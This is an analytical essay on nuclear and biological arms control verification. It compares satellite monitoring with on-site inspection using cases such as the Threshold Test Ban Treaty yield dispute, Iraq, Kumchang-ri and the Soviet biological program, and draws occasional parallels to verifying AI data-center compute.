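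The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty, accusing the Americans of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" while trying to get into its nuclear facilities. Data exchanges also stopped, but both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits.

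For the next three years, the treaty still provided for inspections, but none took place. In January 2025, almost five years after the last inspection, American intelligence was still good enough for the State Department to assess with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. But the department could not certify that Russia had stayed below 1,550 warheads, and thought Russia might have slightly exceeded that number at times in 2024.

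New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported six-month handshake deal to do nothing drastic, which ran out in August. According to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), a Russian diplomat said in July that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons.

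By September the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On November 19 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

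No treaty now limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. Each side still has its satellites, but New START's rules against interfering with them or hiding missiles from them lapsed with the treaty. A separate 1988 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other of long-range missile launches, and Morić and Korda reported in November 2025 that both countries were still doing so.

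### Satellites and agreed displays

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a replacement for New START that would need no regular inspections. The United States and Russia would keep the old limits, resume exchanging data and promise again not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would also adopt "cooperative technical means", under which one country would choose a missile and a time, and the other would expose that missile as a satellite passed over.

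| Question | New START inspectors | Proposed substitute | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a silo or submarine tube hold a missile? | Looked inside | The host opens the door or hatch for a satellite | Decoys and covers could mislead |
| How many warheads does a missile carry? | Counted covered re-entry vehicles | The host uncovers the front section, or both sides assume a fixed number per missile | Satellites cannot tell a warhead from a dummy |
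| Which bomber or mobile launcher is this? | Read an identification tag | The host paints a code or marking on it | Launchers on the move may escape the count |
| Are warheads leaving storage? | Had no right to enter storage sites | Radar satellites look for traces of traffic on access roads | A few weapons could still slip out |

The last of these would go beyond New START. Comparing radar images from two satellite passes over the same ground can reveal disturbances too slight to show in an ordinary photograph. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads to a storage site with compacted sand, or laying heavy chains across them, so that a truck would leave a mark. Inspectors might still make a first visit to sites declared free of nuclear weapons.

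The proposal depends on high-resolution images. Morić and Korda show a commercial satellite image of a submarine with its hatches open, in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters. Five bumps are visible, but they could be either missiles or seals that keep out water. Government satellites take sharper images. In 2019 President Donald Trump published a secret photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts calculated that its resolution was at least 10 centimeters. Morić and Korda think it is feasible to tell a loaded silo from an empty one at that resolution, in good weather and with the host's help.

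Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites have to pass over more often than that to be sure of seeing the work. A host could also add warheads while claiming to do maintenance. Morić and Korda reasonably expect that an abnormal amount of maintenance would eventually look suspicious, but detecting cheating this way would be slow.

Displays have some advantages over visits. They reveal little except the item on display, so they ease the conflict between transparency and secrecy that, according to Coe and Vaynman, makes arms control rare. They also disrupt a base less, so a treaty could allow more of them. In the example with 400 missiles, 40 displays a year would raise the chance of catching extra warheads on five missiles from 12 percent to about 40 percent. And if commercial satellites took the pictures, a government could publish evidence of a violation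 without exposing its own systems. Thomas Paine wanted a civilian satellite for this purpose in 1969.

Morić and Korda concede that their system would at first be less likely to detect cheating than one with inspections. They expect the gap to narrow as analysts learn each side's habits. Their main evidence is the State Department's assessment of January 2025, but it supports them only in part. American analysts were relying on knowledge from decades of inspections and data exchanges, which will go out of date as Russia builds new weapons. The assessment was also weakest on warheads, where a violation would be easiest because both countries could quickly add hundreds of them to missiles they already have.

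Another problem is that the host controls the display. New START inspectors watched a missile's front section from the moment the host removed it, but a satellite can observe it only briefly. Anything the host did between the choice of a missile and the satellite's arrival might go unseen, so the host would have to be given very short notice. Other countries' satellites could also observe the display, although Morić and Korda reply that nuclear states already publish clearer pictures of their re-entry vehicles. Displays work only for objects that an observer can identify from the outside, which excludes the computing inside a data center.

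Later events cast some doubt on Morić and Korda's assumption that Russia's refusal to admit inspectors is the main obstacle to a new agreement, and that an agreement without inspectors would be easier to reach. Putin's offer to keep the New START limits for a year involved no inspectors, and Washington still turned it down. The American demand to include China is at least as large an obstacle. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at just over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so Beijing has little reason to accept limits, however they are checked.

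## Cases where remote and on-site findings can be compared

A comparison of New START with SALT I mixes the effect of inspectors with differences in the weapons, the period and relations between the two governments. More direct evidence comes from the few cases where a government assessed something remotely and people then examined it on the ground. At the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987, the visitors mostly confirmed what the satellites had shown. In four other cases, the on-site findings contradicted the remote ones.

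### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

Verification had little to do with the choice of yield limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993), the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Defense Secretary Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Officials thought seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor compliance with any of these limits. Because weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, the two sides also agreed to tolerate one or two slight accidental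 breaches a year.

Stations all over the world could detect an explosion of this size, but measuring its yield was harder. Seismologists calculated a magnitude from the height of the earliest waves to arrive, corrected for distance and averaged over many stations. They then converted the magnitude into a yield, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The Americans mainly used their own tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara.

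The rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the waves well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same yield. American scientists had known of this problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the formula used for Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

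Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

For a Soviet test exactly at the legal limit, log Y is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get a log Y of (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81, or 2.67, a yield of about 465 kilotons. At the limit, the two formulas differ by only 0.4 of a magnitude, but each tenth raises the estimated yield by about a third. An analyst who corrected for half the difference would still put the legal test at about 265 kilotons. The US government's constants were secret, so its estimates may have differed.

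When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force center that ran the American seismic network began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the center's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because they wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This made legal tests more likely to look illegal. The government later increased the correction several times, but from 1981 to 1990 it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

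Officials also told Congress that the measurements were accurate only to within a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600. A country that repeatedly tested well above the limit would soon have produced a reading too high to attribute to measurement error.

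The best argument for the charge compared Soviet tests from the same area with one another, so it did not depend on knowing the right correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from March 1984, pointed out that this was possible because waves from the same test area pass through the same rock. Most of the tests that seemed too large came from one area, Shagan River. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan had also grown markedly by about 1978, which some critics took to mean that the Soviets had first respected the limit and then ignored it. But the Office of Technology Assessment noted that a similar pattern had appeared there before the treaty. The Soviets might also have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic.

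The office found the statistical evidence more persuasive. With a low correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed 150 kilotons, but so did about the same number of American tests when analysts applied the same method. Any country that tests up to a limit will produce some readings above it. With a fuller correction, the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged almost exactly 150 kilotons. The office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

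Van der Vink and Paine say the charge persisted because officials who wanted to keep testing used doubts about verification to delay a complete ban. They favored such a ban themselves, so their account of the officials' motives needs some caution. But on the technical question, statistical studies at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached the same conclusion as the Office of Technology Assessment.

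### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests on site, with a method called CORRTEX. A crew drills a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into the second hole. The shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder on the surface measures how fast the intact part gets shorter, which happens faster in a larger explosion. The survey of the holes has to be precise, because an error of one meter changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

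In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try out their methods on one explosion at each country's test site. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, both teams attended both tests and brought their own equipment. The yields had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada explosion, on August 17, 1988, cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the instruments. The Soviets let the Americans use their own drilling rig at Semipalatinsk.

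The Soviet explosion followed on September 14. Both governments kept the results secret, but the New York Times reported that the American on-site measurement was 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, found these figures consistent with seismic estimates that allowed for the difference in rock. By the formulas above, an analyst who applied half the proper correction would have estimated about 210 kilotons for an explosion of 119 kilotons, roughly the average of the two figures.

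The result in Nevada was awkward for American officials. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The State Department said the test was within the limit. That was probably true, since CORRTEX had a stated error of about 30 percent, but American officials had been much less forgiving of high readings from Soviet tests.

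The explosion was useful mainly for calibration, since a single legal test could not prove that earlier ones had been legal, especially when the Soviets knew that Americans would be measuring it. Once analysts knew the yield behind one seismic signal from Shagan River, they could check their formula and re-estimate the yields of the previous decade's tests. Each side also gave the other the yields of five past tests. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued before the experiment that a government with illegal tests to hide would never have offered this kind of help.

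In February 1990 the Bush administration's first report on Soviet compliance dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment with this outcome, though better relations with Moscow surely helped too.

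The charge of large violations was almost certainly wrong, but some doubt about small ones remained. Sykes's revised estimates put five Soviet tests from 1976 to mid-1988 at between 157 and 170 kilotons. All five were within the margin of error, but Sykes could not rule out that some tests had exceeded the limit by up to 10 percent. His estimate for an explosion in October 1984 was 170 kilotons, while an earlier calculation by Sykes and others had put it at 140. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) reported that a new formula for the site fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well.

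Estimating a data center's computing capacity from its power supply or cooling equipment involves a similar conversion. If the conversion is wrong for one country's buildings, the estimates for all of them could be too high or too low. Inspectors could then improve many remote estimates by visiting a few sites. These visits would not necessarily reveal secret data centers. CORRTEX could not find secret tests either, because it needed a known explosion and weeks of help from the host.

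### Iraq in 1991

In Iraq, remote monitoring missed most of a nuclear weapons program. So did inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong, although Iraq was doing secret work in other buildings at the same site. When the American-led air campaign began in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites. According to the US Air Force's survey of the war, inspectors later found more than twenty, including sixteen main facilities.

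After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, far more access than arms control treaties usually allow, but the first team walked through a plant at Tarmiya in May without recognizing its purpose. Iraq had built it to enrich uranium with calutrons, which use large electromagnets and which most Western experts considered obsolete. A defector's account and satellite photographs of Iraqis moving equipment helped later inspectors look in the right places. In late June, Iraqi guards kept a team out of a base near Fallujah while trucks carried calutron parts away. The guards fired warning shots when the inspectors photographed the convoy. Iraq admitted the enrichment program in July. That September, inspectors in Baghdad found documents on bomb design, and the Iraqis held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days.

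The inspectors were slower to uncover biological weapons. They visited the main production plant, al-Hakam, in 1991, and the Iraqis told them it made animal feed. Iraq did not admit to producing biological weapons until 1995. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August, Iraq also disclosed a 1990 crash program to build a nuclear bomb with reactor fuel.

### Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from North Korea's nuclear center at Yongbyon. Analysts suspected an underground reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Either would have broken the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program. Satellites could photograph the entrances and the work outside, but not the tunnels.

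North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. It admitted an American team in May 1999, after the United States promised more food aid. The team found a large, unfinished set of tunnels that was mostly empty. The State Department concluded that the site did not contain a reactor or a plutonium plant and was badly designed for either, though it could not rule out some other nuclear use. A second team found the tunnels still empty in May 2000.

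The North Koreans had nine months to remove equipment before the first visit, but they could not easily have changed the layout of the tunnels, so the suspicion was probably wrong. But the visits revealed nothing about other sites. In the same period, North Korea was obtaining uranium enrichment technology from Pakistan, and in 2010 it astonished visiting American scientists by showing them a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

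### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. By then the American government was convinced that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Some of the evidence came from satellite photographs of new construction at former nuclear sites and suspicious trucks at ammunition depots.

The UN team responsible for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles in Iraq, led by Hans Blix, made more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before it left in March 2003, and found no stockpiles. The IAEA, which handled nuclear questions, checked the buildings that had looked suspicious in satellite pictures. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on March 7 that it had found no sign of renewed nuclear work in them. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had shown the council photographs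 of what he said was a chemical weapons site being cleared before an inspection. Blix replied that the activity could just as easily have been routine.

The United States invaded later that month. American-led teams could then search throughout the country, and they found no stockpiles or active nuclear program. In 2005 a presidential commission identified one source of the error. Analysts had believed activity at suspected chemical sites was increasing, but American satellites had also begun photographing those sites more often. Anyone who counts trucks or construction work at data centers could make the same mistake.

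The inspectors found one violation, a missile that could fly somewhat farther than the 150 kilometers Iraq was allowed, and they supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. Iraq had reported the test flights itself. The inspectors had also been partly misled, because Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, and for years afterward the inspectors could not account for those weapons. Blix himself had suspected that Iraq still had some.

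### Missed violations and false alarms

| Case | Judgment from a distance | Finding on the ground | Error in the remote judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests | Likely violations of the 150-kiloton limit | A measured test showed that seismic estimates needed a large correction | False alarm, except perhaps for small excesses |
| Iraq, 1991 | Two nuclear targets | More than twenty nuclear sites | Missed violation |
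| Kumchang-ri, 1999–2000 | Possible reactor or plutonium plant | Empty tunnels | Probable false alarm |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Banned weapons and a revived nuclear program | No stockpiles or nuclear program; one missile with too long a range | False alarm |

Inspection mostly reduced false alarms, as in the invented example with Bayes' rule. In Iraq in 1991 inspectors also uncovered violations that remote monitoring had missed, but they had extraordinary powers and good leads. The inspectors' own mistakes were mostly missed violations, at Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and al-Hakam. The Heritage Foundation had similarly argued in 1987 that inspections on demand could settle specific suspicions, but that the Soviet Union was large enough to hide a missile factory anyway.

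Correcting a false alarm helps only if governments accept the correction. The Bush administration softened the charge about Soviet tests in 1990, and the visits to Kumchang-ri removed an obstacle to talks with North Korea. But in 2003 the inspectors' findings did not prevent the war in Iraq. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon for people working on AI verification, Panda (2026) warns against worst-case thinking and argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. The deliberately small correction of 1977 supports that warning. But worst-case thinking would have helped American analysts assess Iraq before 1991, and their failure then made them more willing to believe the worst in 2002.

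These four cases cannot show how often satellites raise false alarms or miss violations. Governments usually ask to visit places that already look suspicious, so violations that nobody suspects rarely appear in comparisons like these. The Iraqi program of 1991 is in the table largely because Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors. A government with nothing to hide is also more likely to let inspectors in, which makes false alarms look more common than they are. When the IAEA asked in 1993 to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites at Yongbyon that American satellites had photographed, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

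## Agreements without verification, and comparisons across treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspections or any other verification. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for a consultative meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When an American satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, the Soviet Union had already been violating the convention for eight years, on a much larger scale than its violation of the ABM Treaty.

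### The Soviet biological program

*Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military laboratories and nearly 50 other institutes and plants in the Soviet program. They worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat. The violation lasted nearly two decades. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that the program's big expansion began in 1972, the year Moscow endorsed the ban. Chas (2022) writes that the military developed virulent strains of smallpox and mass-produced the virus.

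Satellites could photograph these sites but could not show what they were for. A fermenter that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows bacteria for a vaccine, and both are indoors. The Soviet Union also designed some plants to begin mass production only when war approached, so it did not need large stockpiles in peacetime.

The best early evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When the US government asked about the outbreak in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible for years. The Reagan administration included the biological program in its January 1984 report to Congress, alongside the Krasnoyarsk radar. Both charges were correct. The biological violation was far worse, but photographs could not prove it.

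In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed a Soviet biological weapons effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. According to The Guardian (2001), his account led President Bush and British prime ministers Margaret Thatcher and John Major to confront Gorbachev, mostly in private.

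In January 1991 the Soviets let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites, but insisted that all the work was defensive. Because of Pasechnik, the visitors knew what to look for. At Obolensk, near Moscow, they saw a chamber suited to testing how explosions spread germs, and at the Vector institute in Siberia a scientist let slip that the staff were working with smallpox. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet program in April 1992, and Alibek defected that fall.

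Russia later admitted Western visitors to more civilian sites but never opened the main military laboratories to them. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it and still has an offensive program. Russia denies this. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because outsiders do not know what happens inside the military sites.

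Moscow's reasons for cheating are also less clear than at Krasnoyarsk. A National Defense University paper warns that most of the available information comes from former Biopreparat staff, who were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. Leitenberg and Zilinskas identify one American contribution, a deception campaign in the late 1960s suggesting that the United States had a secret biological weapons program. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never really stopped. Without verification, Moscow had no good way to find out that this belief was wrong.

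Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been expected to submit annual declarations about their biological research. These are easy to falsify because nobody checks them. North Korea reported in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to declare, and has submitted nothing since. China has filed every year since 1989 without mentioning the weapons program that the United States believes it ran until at least the late 1980s.

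### The 1991 pledges on short-range weapons

On September 27, 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy whole categories of short-range nuclear weapons, and challenged Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev answered on October 5 with similar promises, which Yeltsin confirmed and extended in January 1992. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were political statements with no legal force, and Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that they had no means of verification.

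Large cuts followed the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. According to Koch, the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large reduction in its history. Moscow apparently brought all its short-range weapons back to Russian soil. But Koch considers the extent of Soviet and Russian implementation uncertain, and the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that Washington thinks Russia never destroyed everything it promised to. Satellites are little help in checking, because the warheads are small and many of the missiles and aircraft that carry them also carry conventional weapons.

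In 2020 the State Department reported that Russia no longer felt bound by its pledge to eliminate warheads for ground forces and stop making them (The Washington Times, 2020). The pledges probably worked at first because both governments wanted the weapons gone, especially while the Soviet Union was collapsing. Once Russia wanted such weapons again, the pledges did little to restrain it.

### Fourteen compliance records

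The table below puts these cases beside the monitored treaties. Where inspections stopped partway through a treaty, each period has its own row.

| Agreement and period | Verification | Years | Charges | Confirmed violations | Detection lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975– | None | 52 | 5 | 1 | 14.5 years | Partly admitted; current program alleged |
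| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991– | None | 35 | 1 | 0 | – | Large cuts; Russian record uncertain |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003–11 | None of its own | 8 | 0 | 0 | – | Replaced by New START |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972–77 | NTM | 5 | 7 | 0 | – | Main limits kept |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | NTM | 30 | 12 | 1 | 1.5–2.5 years | Radar demolished; US later withdrew |
| SALT II, 1979–86 | NTM, cooperative measures | 7 | 2 | 0 | – | Disputes unresolved |
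| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1976–90 | NTM | 14 | 1 | 0 | – | Charge softened |
| INF Treaty, 2001–19 | NTM | 18 | 2 | 1 | Several years | Never corrected; US withdrew |
| New START, 2020–26 | NTM, data exchange until 2023 | 6 | 1 | 1 | None (open refusal) | Expired |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | NTM, inspections | 13 | 2 | 0 | – | Declared missiles destroyed |
| START, 1994–2009 | NTM, inspections | 15 | 2 | 0 | – | Expired |
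| New START, 2011–20 | NTM, inspections | 9 | 1 | 0 | – | Inspections stopped |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997– | Inspections, including on demand | 30 | 2 | 1 | Up to 3.5 years | Declared stocks destroyed |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970– | Inspections of declared material | 57 | 5 | At least 3 | Most of a decade (Iraq) | Iraq and Libya disarmed; North Korea left |

The verification column lists the arrangements that operated in practice during the period. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty therefore counts as remotely monitored until 1990, when its on-site provisions took effect. The Moscow Treaty is harder to place because, as *Verifying Compliance* (Silverstein, 2023) notes, it relied on START's verification, which lasted until 2009. Years are rounded and run to the end of 2026. For SALT II and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, they include time when the parties observed limits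 that were not legally in force.

Each subject that one side complained about formally or publicly counts as one charge, however often that side repeated it. For treaties with many members, each accused country counts once. The totals are minimums. They include what the State Department calls "concerns", meaning cases where it has doubts but has not determined that a violation took place. The general complaint about Soviet concealment counts under the Interim Agreement, and the dispute over press leaks is left out.

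Confirmed violations are breaches that the violator admitted or that nobody seriously disputes. Late dismantling under SALT I does not count, because it broke the Commission's procedures, not the agreement itself. The entry for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers Iraq, North Korea and Libya, which admitted in December 2003 that it had a secret weapons program. The entries for the INF Treaty and New START are debatable. Russia still denies that its 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty, but the evidence is strong. It also claims it had the right to suspend New START, although nobody disputes that it refused inspections. The detection lag ends when another party has good evidence, so for the Biological Weapons Convention it ends with Pasechnik's defection. The lag would be about five years if it ended with the first American questions about Sverdlovsk.

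### Counting by agreement, year or provision

The higher violation rate among treaties with inspections does not show that inspections are harmful. Four of the five treaties with inspections had a confirmed violation at some point, compared with one of the four monitored only remotely and one of the three unverified agreements. But the INF violation came after inspections had ended, and the New START violation was a refusal to allow inspections, which cannot happen under a treaty that does not require them. The other two violated treaties with inspections each have more than 180 members, so they offer far more opportunities for a violation than a treaty between two countries.

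Counting only American and Soviet or Russian agreements, and only the years when inspectors were at work, reverses the result. There were no confirmed violations in 37 years of inspections, compared with two violations of actual limits, the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729, in 80 years of remote monitoring. Even this difference is weak evidence. If violations occurred at the remote rate of one every 40 years, there would still be about a 40 percent chance of seeing none in 37 years.

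The unit matters just as much when comparing the ABM Treaty with the Biological Weapons Convention. Each had one confirmed violation, so they tie if the unit is the agreement. Per year in force, the convention looks better, with one violation in 52 years against one in 30, but only because it is still in force. Measured by time spent in violation, they are close, at no less than 17 of 52 years for the convention and about 8 of 30 for the ABM Treaty. If the unit is the provision, the Soviet Union broke one of the ABM Treaty's 16 articles and two of the convention's 15. That would put its compliance with the convention at 87 percent, even though it ignored the convention's central ban.

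None of these units measures how serious a violation was, so an unfinished radar counts as one violation, the same as an industry for producing plague and smallpox.

### One violation in two agreements

One of the two satellite-monitored agreements of 1972 was seriously violated. Suppose every such agreement has the same unknown chance, θ, of being seriously violated, and a forecaster starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing the record.

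The probability of one violation in two agreements is proportional to θ(1 − θ). The forecaster's updated distribution is therefore 6θ(1 − θ), which has a mean of 50 percent. The probability that θ lies below some value x is

3x² − 2x³,

which equals 5 percent when x is 0.135 and 95 percent when x is 0.865. The 90 percent interval runs from about 14 to 86 percent. Before seeing any evidence, it ran from 5 to 95 percent, so the two treaties have taught the forecaster very little.

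Of the two unverified agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention had a serious violation and the Moscow Treaty had none, so the estimate is the same as for the satellite group. Adding SALT II and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to the satellite group lowers its mean to 33 percent, with an interval of 8 to 66 percent. The three American-Russian treaties had no confirmed violations while inspections were under way, which gives a mean of 20 percent and an interval of 1 to 53 percent. All of these intervals overlap heavily. If the true rate were near 50 percent, narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side would take about 68 agreements, far more than the superpowers ever signed.

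### Statistical studies of treaties

Larger samples exist, but they mostly cover other kinds of treaties. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarizes a 2022 meta-analysis by Steven Hoffman and co-authors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to an article published by Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. It then combined results from the 82 better studies. To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labor, it converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty).

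Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect overall for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems and the sea. It also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, but complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not.

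This pattern fits the threshold model of deterrence, in which detection deters nobody if being caught has no consequences. The American government now asks for both detection and consequences. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the Senate that Washington wanted "verifiable and enforceable" agreements. But the meta-analysis is poor evidence about satellites or inspectors. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes SALT, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and both START treaties. Its categories of oversight and transparency do not separate remote monitoring from on-site inspection. It also measures whether treaties achieved their aims, not whether states obeyed them. Its Z-statistics do not measure how many violations were prevented, since a small effect in a very large study can produce a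 high Z-statistic.

Cause and effect are also uncertain. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful estimated effects of any treaty, and the studies associated it with more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit. If so, the result partly reflects which governments joined, and similar selection could distort any comparison of arms control treaties.

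Two surveys code how arms control agreements are verified. Silverstein's covers about a century of agreements and records whether each one provides for NTM, inspections by other parties, inspections by an international body, international technical systems or national reporting. Krass's table in the SIPRI study goes up to the mid-1980s and has five columns for monitoring and three for handling disputes. Both surveys record satellite monitoring separately from inspection, but neither records compliance, so they can't be used to estimate how either method affects it.

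Such codes would also need care when combined with compliance records. Krass marks a treaty as using NTM only if it explicitly forbids interference with NTM, which leaves out treaties that were monitored by satellite anyway. Silverstein lists on-site measurement under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, although the treaty had operated without it for 14 years. A statistician who used that code for the whole period would credit or blame inspectors for the compliance record of years before there were any.

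Silverstein also argues that verification may sometimes be unnecessary, citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, is a doubtful example because Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Other countries knew about both attacks, so better monitoring would not have helped much.

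### Why the records differ

The chance that a violation would be discovered varied enormously between agreements. The same table drawn up in early 1989 would have wrongly suggested that states keep unverified agreements better than satellite-monitored ones. It would have shown no confirmed violation of the Biological Weapons Convention and one violation of the ABM Treaty, which only Moscow still denied. Pasechnik revealed the Soviet biological weapons program later that year. Other violations of the unverified agreements may still be undiscovered.

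Relations between the parties also changed. Most of the 37 years of inspections without a confirmed violation came after the Cold War, when Moscow wanted Western cooperation. The Vienna Document, a European agreement under which states report large troop movements and accept inspections, shows how inspections can fail when relations are worse. According to the U.S. Department of State (2023), Latvia asked on January 10, 2022, to inspect an area near Bryansk, in western Russia. Russia agreed the next day, then canceled on January 21, citing COVID-19. Russia had massed troops in three areas without the required notice, and satellites had shown the buildup for months before it invaded Ukraine on February 24.

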